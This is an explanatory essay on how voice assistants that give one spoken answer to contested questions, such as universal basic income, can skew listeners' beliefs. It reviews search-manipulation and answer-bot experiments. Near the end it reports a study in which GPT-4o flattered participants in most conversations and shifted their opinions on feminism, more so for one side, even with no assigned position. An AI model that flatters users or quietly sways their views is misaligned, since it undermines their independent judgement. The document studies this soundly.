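# Voice assistants and contested questions: the risks of giving one spoken answer

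## How a spoken answer differs from a results page and a cited chat answer

A voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or Google's Gemini, is software that takes a spoken question and replies in speech. People talk to these assistants through smart speakers, phones, watches, headphones and cars. Most requests are routine. Rosie Jones of Spotify said at a 2019 research seminar, reported in *Conversational Search* (2020), that music made up around a quarter of all queries to assistants such as Alexa and Google Home. One short reply is usually enough for a song, a timer or tomorrow's weather.

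People also ask smart speakers harder questions, such as whether zoos should exist. They usually get a single spoken answer, as they would if they asked about the weather. This is one reply read aloud, without alternatives and often without a source.

A contested question is one on which informed people who reason carefully still disagree about facts, values or both. Zoos are one example. Another is universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the state to everyone, regardless of means or willingness to work. Economists disagree about how far people would cut their working hours, and two people who accept the same forecast may still disagree about whether income should depend on work. Loud public argument alone does not make a question contested in this sense, because people also argue about matters that the evidence has settled. Separate tests are needed to tell the two apart.

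Epistemic risk is the risk that people form false, one-sided or overconfident beliefs because of how information reaches them. It can arise even when every sentence in an answer is true. For example, a listener who hears only three accurate points in favour of a basic income learns something but gets a one-sided view of the question.

### One question in three systems

Someone who types "Is universal basic income good for society?" into a search engine gets a page of links to several sources, ranked by the search engine. An encyclopedia entry might come first, followed by a campaign group's page, a newspaper column against the idea and an evaluation of a pilot scheme. Above them there may be a featured snippet, which is a passage from one web page shown in its own box. Even before reading an argument, the searcher can see from the headlines that people disagree, and can get some idea from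 the publishers' names of who is on which side.

A chatbot with web search gives the user a cited chat answer, a few paragraphs whose statements carry links. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) describes how many systems now return generated text grounded in retrieved documents, where a search engine would return a ranking of those documents. The system now selects sources before the user sees anything, and its selection can be narrow. *Search Engines in an AI Era* (2024), a study of such "answer engines", found that people using ordinary search often looked beyond the top five results, while the answer engines relied on the top two or three.

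If the person asks a smart speaker while cooking, it might reply, "Universal basic income can reduce poverty and give people more security, though critics worry about the cost." This is a reasonable sentence of seventeen words, which takes about seven seconds to say. It mentions critics, but the listener does not learn who they are, how strong their case is or whether cost is their main objection, and has nothing to look at afterwards.

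| | Ranked results | Cited chat answer | Single spoken answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources the user can see | Often about ten links, each with its publisher | Usually a handful, linked from the text | None; at best the user hears one or two names |
| Can the user see the order? | Yes, as positions on the page | The order of the text, but not the ranking behind it | No; the user hears one item and cannot tell what it outranked |
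| Reread | Yes | Yes | Only by asking again, and the wording may change |
| Skip | Yes, to any link | Yes, by scanning | No, short of interrupting |
| Check | Open several pages and compare them | Follow the links | Ask a further question or pick up another device |
| Keep a record | Page address and browser history | Saved conversation | Nothing in the room; some assistants keep a log in an app |

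The table describes pure forms. A smart display that speaks a sentence and shows a paragraph with links falls between the last two columns, and a phone can switch between formats within one conversation.

Reading a results page aloud is impractical because speech is linear and vanishes once spoken. *Towards Investigating Biases in Spoken Conversational Search* (Pathiyan Cherumanal, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) contrasts speech with the "ten blue links", which a searcher can inspect at any point in a session. The experiment it proposes would use four spoken results per topic, each a summary of under thirty words, where an earlier study on screens had used ten results. Four such summaries still take most of a minute to hear, which is a long time to listen to a loudspeaker.

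Speech also lacks the visual signals that help a reader find what matters. Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) point to bold type and source labels beside the text, neither of which has an automatic equivalent in sound. They report from earlier research that sighted people recall less of what they hear in audio-only settings, and that the effort of following speech can leave less capacity for critical thinking. A sighted listener may draw a conclusion from only the first few sentences.

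When a query could mean several things, search engines typically diversify the results page to include something for each meaning. Hamed Zamani, then at Microsoft, observed in *Conversational Search* that this does not work on voice-only devices, which cannot present as many results. Diversification also puts a critic of basic income on the same page as an advocate, so its loss matters for contested questions as well as ambiguous ones.

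The wording of spoken questions adds to the problem. People tend to speak to assistants in full sentences, which carry assumptions. Ji and colleagues give the example of someone who asks why renewable energy is inefficient rather than how efficient it is. On a results page, a loaded question may still bring up a headline that contradicts its assumption. With one spoken reply, the assumption stands unless the reply challenges it.

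### From the microphone to the loudspeaker

A spoken answer passes through four stages, and each can shape what the listener ends up believing.

The first is speech recognition. The device waits for a wake word such as "Alexa", records what follows and converts the sound into text. A user with no screen cannot see the query as the system understood it, so mistakes are easy to miss. *Delphic Costs and Benefits in Web Search* (2023), an analysis of the time and effort that searching takes, concludes that voice makes very short queries easier and long ones difficult, with quite a high risk of miscommunication in both cases. The difficulty of long queries pushes people towards blunt questions. "Is basic income good?" is much easier to say in one breath than a question about a basic income of a certain size, funded by a certain tax.

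Next, the software works out whether the words are a command or a question. For a question, it searches a web index, a database or a licensed news feed. At this stage the system may well hold documents on both sides of the question.

Then it has to turn them into one reply, and this step narrows the range of views the most. Older assistants mainly picked a passage, often from Wikipedia or the page behind a featured snippet, and read it out, sometimes naming the site first. Finally, speech synthesis converts the text into sound, and links and footnotes drop out unless the designers have arranged for spoken words to replace them.

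Language models changed the third stage. An assistant built on one can write a new reply, drawing on several documents or on what the model learned in training. Amazon (2025) described Alexa+, the version of Alexa built on language models, as a system that selects the best model for each task from a range including Amazon's own Nova models and those of the AI company Anthropic. Some newer systems merge the stages. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, can take in and produce audio within one model, with no separate transcript in between.

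The change from reading out web passages to generating replies has made it easier for voice assistants to present more than one view on a contested question, but harder for them to attribute their answers. A passage from a single web page has that page's point of view, and an assistant that reads it out can do little about this. An assistant that generates its reply can put two positions into one sentence, explain a term and take a follow-up question. But an assistant reading out a passage can name its author in a couple of words, while a generated reply may blend five documents, or rest on none that anyone could identify, so an honest attribution is harder to work out and takes longer to say.

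Listeners were losing track of authorship even before assistants began composing their own answers. Volunteers write Wikipedia's articles, but when an assistant reads them out, users take the material to be the assistant's own, according to NewsLab's summary of *Browsing with Alexa*, a 2021 article by Simone Natale and Henry Cooke. When the assistant's software composes the sentence, that impression is partly correct, but the people whose work lies behind the sentence are even less visible.

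Asking again does not help much either. In a user study of typed chat, *How does AI chat change search behaviors?* (2023), one participant said that rewording a query in ordinary search brought up many different answers, while the chat kept giving about the same one. Another complained that the chat did not show where its facts came from. The chat in that study had no links. Bing's new chat, released to a limited group that spring, already did, but a spoken answer has no place for the links that address this complaint on a screen.

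### The dilemma of the direct answer

*The dilemma of the direct answer* (Potthast, Hagen and Stein, 2020) traces how search engines changed over time. At first they compiled sources that matched a query. Later they became able to recommend a single source, and then to extract an answer from it, a role the paper likens to an oracle's. The dilemma is that users appear to prefer direct answers, but this preference has greater drawbacks for both users and developers than it first seems.

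In a talk at the 2019 seminar, Martin Potthast described the tradeoff in giving a single answer: it is fast and convenient, but it risks errors and "a reduced hypothesis space for decision making", meaning that people consider fewer possible answers when making up their minds. Someone who skims a results page on basic income may notice that the verdict depends on how large the payment is, or on whether it replaces other benefits. Someone who only hears that basic income reduces poverty but costs a lot may never think of either. Potthast considers voice the extreme case because voice-only systems usually give no hint that other answers exist.

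Better models make fewer errors, but they do not by themselves widen the range of answers a listener considers. They may even narrow it, because a fluent and accurate reply gives the listener less reason to keep looking. A listener who hears only one reply also has less to scrutinise, with no second account to compare it with and no publisher's name that might raise a doubt.

*Design Challenges for a Multi-Perspective Search Engine* (2021) reports how people responded to a prototype that sorted search results by the answer they gave, shown next to Google's ordinary results. Some participants wanted a direct answer even to a controversial query, and one dismissed Google's page as a collection of articles "without any real answers". Others liked having an organised list that helped them decide what to open. One participant found the prototype more biased than Google, although both showed the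 same articles, because the prototype stated each article's position openly. These are individual comments about screens, so they don't establish what share of listeners would want a single answer. They do show that a balanced list will disappoint some users, and that labelling each side's position can make a system seem biased.

Potthast's summary adds that the convenience of direct answers "apparently outweighs their risks". This seems to describe users' behaviour accurately, but it is weak evidence that they are better off, because people can only weigh risks they notice. Travellers who are told the wrong train time soon find out on the platform, but people who ask about basic income may never learn that the answer left out an argument.

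The comparison can also overstate the advantages of a results page. Ten links help only readers who look past the first one or two, and many do not. For someone in a hurry, a fair spoken summary of both sides may well be better than the opening paragraph of whichever campaign group ranks highest, but the listener cannot tell whether the summary they heard was fair.

### What speech makes possible

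Any rule for spoken answers should account for what people would lose if assistants declined to give them. Ji and colleagues name three groups who could benefit from spoken search: people with visual impairments, people with low literacy, and sighted people who are driving, cooking or exercising. *Conversational Search* adds the example of someone repairing a dishwasher, and suggests that people may learn more about a topic from a conversation that unfolds as a narrative. It also lists reasons people take questions to another person, such as getting a synthesis of a complex topic, and expects them to want the same from a machine. Basic income is one such topic.

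The case for a spoken answer is strongest for people who have no easy alternative. A screen reader, software that reads a screen aloud, lets a blind person use a results page, but it reads the links one after another. For someone who reads with difficulty, a page of ten links or a chat answer full of citations may be no help. A spoken answer plausibly helps both groups, but the papers that list these benefits mostly assume them without measuring them.

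Ji and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that sighted people are generally worse than people with visual impairments at understanding information by ear. A long spoken answer that a sighted user struggles to follow may suit a practised blind listener, which is a reason to let users set the length and pace.

The most obvious fix is to give a brief spoken answer and send the rest to a screen. This works for someone on a sofa with a phone, but it doesn't help a driver and does little for someone who can't read the text, and these are some of the people for whom voice is most valuable. They need to hear the alternatives and the source in the answer itself, or be able to get them by asking a follow-up question aloud.

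Voice also excludes some people. NewsLab's summary of Natale and Cooke mentions users with speech or hearing impairments, and speakers of minority languages, for which companies have less of the data that speech systems need. Natale and Cooke conclude that people need a variety of interfaces.

### The main assistants in late 2026

Amazon (2026) said on 28 October that "hundreds of millions" of customers were using its new Alexa experiences, and that they were talking to Alexa two to three times more. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping assistant had over 400 million users in a year. The two figures may overlap, and a count of shoppers is a poor measure of how many people ask questions aloud. Neither figure measures how many of the questions are contested. If one in a hundred of 200 million customers asked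 one contested question a month, Alexa would give two million answers a month to questions on which informed people disagree.

Amazon sells Alexa devices with and without screens. The range it announced in October includes the Echo Dot, a speaker, and the Echo Show 16, which has a display. Amazon says Alexa+ is also available in a mobile app, on the web and on Fire TV. The same question can therefore produce only speech on one device and speech with text on another. Amazon advertises partnerships with the Associated Press, Reuters, The Washington Post and more than 200 other outlets. From such a list, customers can learn what Alexa+ may draw on, but not which outlet, if any, supports the answer they have just heard.

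Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt version of its assistant, on 8 June. It generates answers from the web "on virtually any topic", takes follow-up questions, and works on screens, through AirPods and in cars. A new Siri app saves past conversations and syncs them across a user's devices, so someone who asks a question while out walking can read the exchange later. This gives users a record that speech alone doesn't provide, if they think to look at it. Apple released its autumn software updates on 14 September, and Siri AI reached more languages on 26 October, according to Apple's news listing.

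Apple has said little about sources. Its support page for Applebot, the program that collects web pages for its services, states that Siri's answers to questions about the world "may include links to sources and websites". The trade publication Search Engine Journal found no other mention of source links in the June announcements, and no explanation of when or how often links would appear. *Siri AI Hands On*, a review of the released product, describes asking aloud for a walk with a view of the sunrise. Siri spoke a short recommendation, showed text with the key words in bold, and gave more detail when the reviewer swiped down. This layering works well for a walk, but for a question about basic income it would matter a great deal which part Siri spoke and which part appeared only after a swipe.

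Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT began as typed chatbots and added speech later. Their apps still support written conversations, in which answers can include links. A user who talks to either one with the phone in hand gets something close to a cited chat answer. If the phone is in a pocket and the user is wearing earphones, they get a single spoken answer, whatever is on the screen.

Someone who doubts one assistant can ask another, but the second opinion may be less independent than it seems. Apple describes the models behind Siri as "custom-built in collaboration with Google and its Gemini models", according to Search Engine Journal, which notes that Apple has not explained how closely Siri's answers will match Gemini's. Matching answers from Siri and Gemini could therefore reflect shared technology as easily as agreement among the sources.

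## Estimating how far one answer can move opinion

A one-sided answer does harm only if it changes what people think, so the size of that change matters as much as how often assistants give such answers. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology in California, has run a long series of experiments to measure the change. He and his co-workers started with biased search rankings, moved on to answer boxes and then built an imitation of Alexa. Their figure for one biased spoken answer is 43.8%, which is easy to misread and comes from people choosing between two politicians they had barely heard of.

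### How the experiments work

Nearly all of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. The researchers recruit people with no settled preference, usually by asking Americans about an election in another country.
2. Everyone reads a short, neutral biography of each of two candidates. In the later studies these are about 120 to 150 words long.
3. Participants rate each candidate for likeability, trust and overall impression. They mark their preference on an 11-point scale with one candidate's name at each end, and then say whom they would vote for if they had to choose today.
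4. The researchers assign them at random to material that favours one candidate, the other or, in a control group, neither.
5. Participants answer the same questions again, including the vote.
6. Finally, they say whether anything about the material "bothered" them. The researchers count people as having noticed the bias if their comments contain words such as "biased" or "slanted".

The open question at the end doesn't prompt people to think about bias. But it misses anyone who noticed bias and didn't mention it, or who described it in other words, so the reported shares who noticed it are minimums.

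The main measure is vote manipulation power, or VMP. If *p* people choose the favoured candidate before seeing the material and *p′* choose that candidate afterwards, then

VMP = (*p′* − *p*) / *p*

Suppose that 50 people out of 100 choose the favoured candidate at the start. A VMP of 43.8% means that the number of supporters rises from 50 to about 72, a gain of about 22 percentage points. It does not mean that 44 people in every hundred changed their vote. The gain is also a net figure, so it could come from 25 people moving towards the candidate and three moving away.

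When the starting split is even, VMP equals the winning margin. A VMP of 44%, for example, turns 50 votes out of 100 into 72, a lead of 44 points. This makes VMP convenient for discussing elections, but it is harder to interpret when the starting split is uneven. If only 20 of the 100 favour the candidate at the start, a VMP of 44% adds about nine votes. If 80 do, VMP cannot exceed 25%, because only 20 votes are left to win. In one subgroup of eight people in the Alexa study, VMP was 300%, so either one supporter became four or two became eight.

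### Biased rankings and warnings about them

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments in the United States and India. Biased search rankings shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and by much more in some demographic groups. In one experiment with over 2,000 participants from all 50 US states, the number who said they would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 37.1%, a measure the paper calls vote manipulation power (VMP). Only 8.6% of participants showed signs of noticing the bias, and they moved further towards the favoured candidate than the rest. Placing a result for the other candidate third or fourth was enough to stop anyone noticing.

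Even the researchers' own summaries can mislead. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a later paper from Epstein's group, describes the 2015 work as shifting the preferences "of between 20% and 80% of undecided voters". This wording presents a relative increase as a share of voters. From an even split, a VMP of 20% is a net shift of ten voters in every hundred.

The best-documented repeat of the ranking experiment also tested a remedy. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) recruited 3,600 people, most of them American, in the days before the 2015 British election. Everyone could open the same 30 web pages, half favouring David Cameron and half favouring his opponent, Ed Miliband. Only the order differed between groups. The results appeared six to a screen, so someone in the Cameron group had to pass 15 pro-Cameron results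 before reaching the first one for Miliband, halfway down the third screen.

A third of the participants saw no warning. Another third saw a caution symbol on a banner identifying the candidate the ranking favoured. The rest saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing which candidate that result favoured.

| Warning | VMP | Gain from an even split | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | About 20 points | 8.1% |
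| Banner | 22.1% | About 11 points | 21.5% |
| Banner and a mark on each result | 13.8% | About 7 points | 23.4% |

One warning cut the effect by nearly half and the other by about two-thirds, but only a ranking that alternated between the candidates removed it. Without a warning, people who noticed the bias again moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who did not (a VMP of 67.9% against 36.8%). With the banner, they moved slightly less (16.7% against 23.6%). People who noticed the bias without a warning may have taken it as a sign that the search engine had found the better candidate, whereas those shown the banner were warned plainly that the order was slanted.

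The detailed marks seem to have worked by changing what people read. Participants who saw them spent more time on lower results, especially around the sixteenth, where the marks switched from one candidate to the other. A spoken answer has no lower results, so a warning that it leans one way cannot send listeners to the other side unless the assistant also offers that side. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues cite a similar finding from an experiment by Ludolph and colleagues on vaccination searches, in which general warnings about misleading information did little unless clear factual information came with them.

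### Answer boxes and an imitation Alexa

Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, studied what happens when people get an answer instead of a list of search results, or along with one. They use "answer bot effect" to mean the extent to which such answers change opinions and behaviour. Their three experiments included a total of 1,736 American participants.

In Experiment 1, 421 people researched Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for Australian prime minister in 2010, on an imitation of Google. Everyone saw rankings biased towards one candidate. About half also saw an answer box that openly favoured the same candidate; in one version, it described Gillard as "the better candidate". VMP was 44.1% without the box and 48.7% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The box led people to open fewer results, an average of 3.35 against 4.25 without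 it. According to the paper's abstract, answer boxes can also reduce search times, but the 5.5% drop in this experiment was well within chance.

Experiment 2 tested the box without a biased ranking. The results alternated between Gillard and Abbott, and 119 of the 177 participants also saw a box favouring one of them. VMP in these groups was 38.6%, and the average preference moved from 0.08 to 0.97 on a scale from −5 to +5, where positive numbers favour the candidate favoured by the box. One biased passage above a balanced page therefore moved votes about as much as a biased ranking had in the earlier studies.

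Although the votes shifted, ratings of the candidates on trust, likeability and overall impression did not move significantly towards the favoured one. The researchers attribute this to the box containing almost no information. It may also mean that people are easily swayed when forced to choose between two strangers. Such votes can shift even without bias. In the control group of 58 people, who saw balanced results and no box, support for Gillard rose from 41% to 52%, a relative increase of about a quarter, which the researchers reasonably treat as chance.

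Only Experiment 3 bears directly on voice assistants. The researchers built a simulator called Dyslexa, and 1,138 participants used it to learn about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. Each participant saw a list of ten questions on a screen and clicked on one, and Dyslexa spoke the answer. On homelessness, for instance, it gave a figure from the charity Mission Australia for the number of people sleeping on the streets. It then said that both candidates opposed homelessness but only the favoured one had published a proposal to help.

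Participants had to ask one, four or six questions, depending on their group. In two groups, the researchers made the second answer favour the other candidate, as a "mask" to make the bias harder to notice. The table covers the participants who heard biased answers.

| Answers heard | People | VMP | Average preference before and after | Effect size (*d*) | Noticed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
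| One | 142 | 43.8% | 0.61 to 1.70 | 0.42 | 4.9% |
| Four, all one way | 153 | 59.5% | −0.01 to 2.41 | 0.93 | 23.5% |
| Four, second one masked | 156 | 59.2% | −0.10 to 1.38 | 0.52 | 5.1% |
| Six, all one way | 145 | 65.8% | 0.21 to 2.67 | 1.04 | 40.7% |
| Six, second one masked | 154 | 50.0% | 0.20 to 2.26 | 0.79 | 7.1% |

The preference scale again runs from −5 to +5, with positive numbers for the favoured candidate. The effect size *d* is the shift relative to how widely people's answers varied. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each group also had controls, who heard answers that favoured the two men alternately or, if they heard only one answer, a randomly chosen one. The controls' votes changed by 0% to 7.1%.

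The first answer produced most of the shift. From an even split, the VMPs for one, four and six unmasked answers correspond to gains of about 22, 30 and 33 percentage points. An assistant that gives a single slanted answer therefore has much of the influence it would have in a longer exchange with the same slant.

The masked groups suggest that adding a token objection does not fix a one-sided answer. When one of the four answers favoured the opponent, VMP hardly changed (59.2% against 59.5% without the mask), but the share of people who noticed bias fell from 23.5% to 5.1%. The mask did reduce the shift on the preference scale, from about 2.4 points to 1.5, but not by enough to change many votes. With six answers, the mask also lowered VMP, to 50.0%. In both cases it reduced suspicion far more than it reduced influence.

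Of the 142 people who heard only one answer, and so had nothing to compare it with, seven reported bias. Epstein, Lee and colleagues argue that people who notice bias in a spoken answer trust it less, unlike people who notice it in a ranking. The evidence for this is mixed. Among those who heard four unmasked answers, VMP was 21.7% for people who noticed bias and 75.0% for the rest. Among those who heard six, it was 63.3% and 67.4%, which is no real difference. In the other groups, too few people noticed bias to make a comparison. Experiment 2 supports the argument, since VMP was 12.5% for people who noticed bias and 44.4% for the rest, but people who had already decided to vote the other way may have been more likely to report bias.

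### How far the simulator's result reaches

The participants in Experiment 3 knew almost nothing about the candidates. On a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("quite familiar"), they rated their familiarity with Morrison at 1.14 and with Shorten at 1.05. The researchers wanted this because it guaranteed undecided voters. But a single answer could then be much of what a participant knew about the two men, alongside a biography that mentioned university degrees and past jobs but no policies.

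Biased rankings can sway even people who are familiar with a candidate. Participants in the 2017 ranking study rated their familiarity with Cameron at 5.2 on average, and biased rankings still produced a VMP of 39.0%. But most of these participants were Americans with no stake in the result. None of these experiments shows how one spoken answer affects people who have followed an issue for years.

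The researchers also left out "hot-button issues such as abortion", with good reason. If Dyslexa had said that Morrison wanted to protect abortion rights, supporters of those rights would have moved towards him and opponents away, and the average would have hidden both movements. On most of the remaining topics, nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as less homelessness, safer roads or better care for the elderly, so these are not contested questions in the sense used here. Two of the ten questions, on forgiving student debt and on dropping standardised test scores from college admissions, were more divisive, but the results pool them with the rest. The experiment therefore mostly measured how people choose between unfamiliar candidates after hearing that one will do more about a shared goal, which is different from measuring whether one answer can change a listener's mind about abortion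 or basic income.

The two biased conditions used nearly identical answers with the names swapped. One group heard that Morrison wanted closer ties with the United States while Shorten wanted more trade with Russia and China, and the other group heard the reverse. This is good experimental practice because any difference in votes must come from which name went with which claim, but it also means that many participants heard something false. For example, one script said that the favoured candidate had lost his brother to a reckless driver, and this was said of Morrison in one group and Shorten in the other, whether or not it was true of either.

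Participants who heard that only one candidate had a plan for homeless people had a sensible reason to vote for him. Much of the 43.8% may therefore reflect ordinary learning from a source they had no reason to doubt. The result is still worrying, because people accepted invented claims after one hearing. But it concerns belief in false statements of fact, whereas many one-sided answers to contested questions consist of true statements that leave out the other side.

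The study also does not show whether the voice made any difference. No group read Dyslexa's answers as text, and no group researched the same election with a ranked list. The 43.8% for one spoken answer is higher than the 38.6% for an answer box in Experiment 2, but this does not establish that speech is more persuasive, because the two experiments used different candidates, biographies and kinds of claim. The box mostly asserted that one candidate was better, while Dyslexa gave reasons. Isolating the effect of the voice would take an experiment that gives people the same words as speech and as text.

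The scripts also make it hard to isolate the effect of naming a source. Most of Dyslexa's answers mentioned one, such as the Daily Mail, Forbes or "recent media reports", but often only for a background statistic and not for the claim about the candidate that followed. The answer on homelessness cites Mission Australia for the number of people on the streets but gives no source for the statement that only one candidate has a plan. A listener could easily think the source supported both. Because the researchers did not compare answers with and without sources, it is unclear how much naming them contributed to the answers' effect on opinion.

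Participants voted again within minutes of hearing the answers, and nobody checked whether the change lasted a week. Yet Epstein, Lee and colleagues use the answer-box figure to calculate that if 10% of 150 million American voters were undecided and relied on computers for answers, biased answers could shift over 2.9 million votes. The arithmetic is right. Ten percent of 150 million is 15 million, half of them would start out against the favoured candidate, and 39% of 7.5 million is 2.9 million. But the estimate assumes that undecided Americans know as little about their own candidates as they do about Australian ones, that every answer system favours the same candidate, and that voters hear nothing else that influences them. Epstein (2023) presented these claims to a US Senate subcommittee in *America's Digital Shield* and appended the 2015 paper.

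The experiment still resembles some real uses of an assistant. A voter who asks about school board candidates, or someone who hears of basic income on the radio and asks Alexa what it is, may know as little as the participants did. The first answer such people hear can be most of what they know about the subject.

### Replications and a null result

The effect of search rankings has better support than the effect of spoken answers. The 2017 study used a different election and found almost the same VMP as the original (39.0% against 37.1%). Two of its four authors, David Lazer and Christo Wilson, had not worked on the 2015 paper, and three were then at Northeastern University. The team also posted its data and code. However, the study is only partly independent because Epstein was still the lead author.

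Epstein's group says that others have confirmed the effect many times. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a 2024 paper presented as a close replication, cites fifteen works as partial or full replications. But the group uses the term broadly. The 2022 paper's list of replications includes relevant studies that did not repeat the experiment. One, as the paper describes it elsewhere, found a liberal bias in Google's news boxes, which is a finding about what Google showed, not about whether readers changed their minds. Another, the vaccination study by Ludolph and colleagues, put its search results in random order and tested warnings and explanations.

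A direct challenge came from Tim Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. In a preregistered study, they recruited people with mild opinions on five debated topics and showed them search results that were balanced overall but ranked with different degrees of bias. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the ranking, so the order had no detectable effect of its own. An exploratory analysis suggested that people moved towards the majority view among the results they read.

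That explanation can account for both sets of findings. In Epstein's ranking experiments, everyone had access to a balanced set of pages, but the pages for one candidate filled the first two screens. People in the 2022 study opened about four results. Anyone in Epstein's experiments who opened only the top four would have read one side. The apparent effect of order may therefore largely be an effect of which pages people read. If so, the null result is little reassurance about voice assistants. A listener who gets one spoken answer has no lower results to open, so whoever composes the answer decides everything the listener is exposed to.

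Epstein's group has responded to doubts mainly by citing its own further studies. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, one of them found that biased results could change undecided people's opinions on non-political topics. The focus on undecided people may explain some of the disagreement, since the participants in the study by Draws and colleagues already leaned one way.

The group also theorizes that rankings are so powerful because most searches are for simple facts and the right answer is usually at the top. Through daily use, people learn to trust whatever ranks highest, and they carry that trust over to questions with no single right answer. An assistant that gets the weather and football scores right every morning would seem to build much the same trust, although the 2022 paper treats the effect as specific to lists. None of these experiments tested whether assistants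 have this effect.

The follow-up work on spoken answers comes from the same group. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* and *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* both used the Alexa simulator again to study what happens when people encounter the same bias on several platforms or several times. The 43.8% is thus a result from one laboratory, based on 142 people who each heard one answer.

### Live conversation with a language model

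Dyslexa played recorded answers, whereas newer assistants can hold a conversation. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tested one on a topic people already had opinions about. They asked 616 people in Britain how far feminism had gone, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Participants then talked aloud for up to 12 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could interrupt as they could a person. The conversations lasted just over ten minutes on average, and participants then answered the question again.

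The researchers randomly assigned participants to four conditions. In two of them, the researchers told the model that it supported one position and should maintain it "if tenable". In a third, the model discussed the question without an assigned position. They never told it to persuade anyone. The fourth group, a control, had no conversation and instead recorded a short statement of their own views.

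| Condition | People | Average change | Estimated effect compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 164 | −0.22 | n/a |
| No assigned position | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 |
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 |

The last column shows the estimated effect on someone who began at the midpoint of the scale, from a statistical model that accounts for people's starting opinions. All three effects are statistically significant. The AI model moved people towards whichever position it held, but two and a half times as far when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough. It also moved people in that direction when it had no assigned position.

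People who initially disagreed with the "not far enough" position moved the most. The estimates imply an effect of about −1.7 points for someone who started at 8, compared with −0.2 for someone who started at 2. Some of this difference may arise because people who already hold a view strongly can't move much further toward it.

The transcripts suggest one reason for the lopsided result. When GPT-4o argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it brought in new evidence in 98% of conversations and addressed opponents' reasons in 83%. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed opponents' reasons in only 24.5% of conversations, and it hedged and changed the subject far more often. Frantzi and colleagues think the model argued better for the position that matched tendencies from its training, but they acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for "too far" may simply be scarcer.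 Another AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced these counts, and the researchers checked its coding against human coders on 19 transcripts.

GPT-4o flattered and accommodated people in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the condition. This behavior was associated with how persuasive people found the conversation and how closely they thought the model agreed with them, but not with how far their opinions moved. People also rated the conversations about equally persuasive in all three conditions, although the actual shifts in opinion differed a great deal. A company that relies on satisfaction surveys could therefore fail to notice that its assistant is swaying users.

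The shift in the condition with no assigned position is the most relevant to everyday use but the hardest to interpret. The control group spent less time on the subject than people who talked about it for ten minutes. Thinking about equality for longer might itself have moved opinions in the same direction, even in a conversation with a neutral person. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give the more socially acceptable answer. A control group that talked to someone for equally long would have helped to rule out both explanations.

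The study covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only once after the conversation. About 29% of those who passed the first attention check are missing from the final sample. Many of them never got the conversation to start, and dropout rates did not differ significantly between conditions. Like Experiment 3, the study had no text version for comparison. It tested an exchange of about 16 turns, so its results do not estimate the effect of a single spoken answer.

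But comparing this result with the Alexa simulator's gives a sense of how much prior opinion matters. In the simulator, one short scripted answer moved people's preference between two Australians they didn't know by 1.1 points on an 11-point scale. Moving opinions on feminism by the same amount took ten minutes of live argument, even on the side the model argued best.

Text-chat studies are far larger, and their effects range more widely. The effects in *The AI's Poker Face* run from about 4 to 10 points when rescaled to 100. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain chat about 707 political issues with 19 models whose task was to persuade them. Opinions shifted by about 9 points out of 100 on average, and by about 16 with the set-up optimised for persuasion. Effects on opinions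 of well-known candidates can be much smaller. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US election. Likely Trump voters moved about 4 points towards Harris, and likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, the shifts were closer to 10 points. For voters who know the candidates, the results of these election experiments are a better guide than the simulator's 43.8%.

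The newest large study also suggests why speech might weaken this kind of persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did, largely because the systems could produce information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. A voice assistant works under similar limits, because listening to a page of arguments takes much longer than skimming it. It may have to persuade with fewer facts, which makes the choice of those facts more important.

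## Comparing highlighted and cited answers on a screen

Featured snippets and cited chat answers are both close to a single spoken answer, but they let people look further, through the list below the snippet or the links in the chat answer. How much people lose when a voice assistant drops the list and the links depends on how much they use them.

### How a search engine picks a featured snippet

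Google's help pages explain that featured snippets come from its ordinary search listings, and that automated systems decide whether a page would make a good snippet for a particular search. Research systems show one way this can work. They rank pages for the query, split them into passages and give these to a language model trained in reading comprehension, which selects the text that best answers the question. Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022), in *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements*, used such a model to make snippets for an experiment, then had judges rate how useful each candidate was as an answer.

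A passage can look like a good answer without being fair. For "Is universal basic income good for society?", a paragraph that begins "Basic income reduces poverty" looks more like an answer than three sentences on why economists disagree. Google said in August 2022 that its systems had begun to check whether several high-quality sources agree with the highlighted words in a snippet. This check is sensible for a question like how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, but good sources disagree about basic income, so a strict version of the check would show no snippet for that question.

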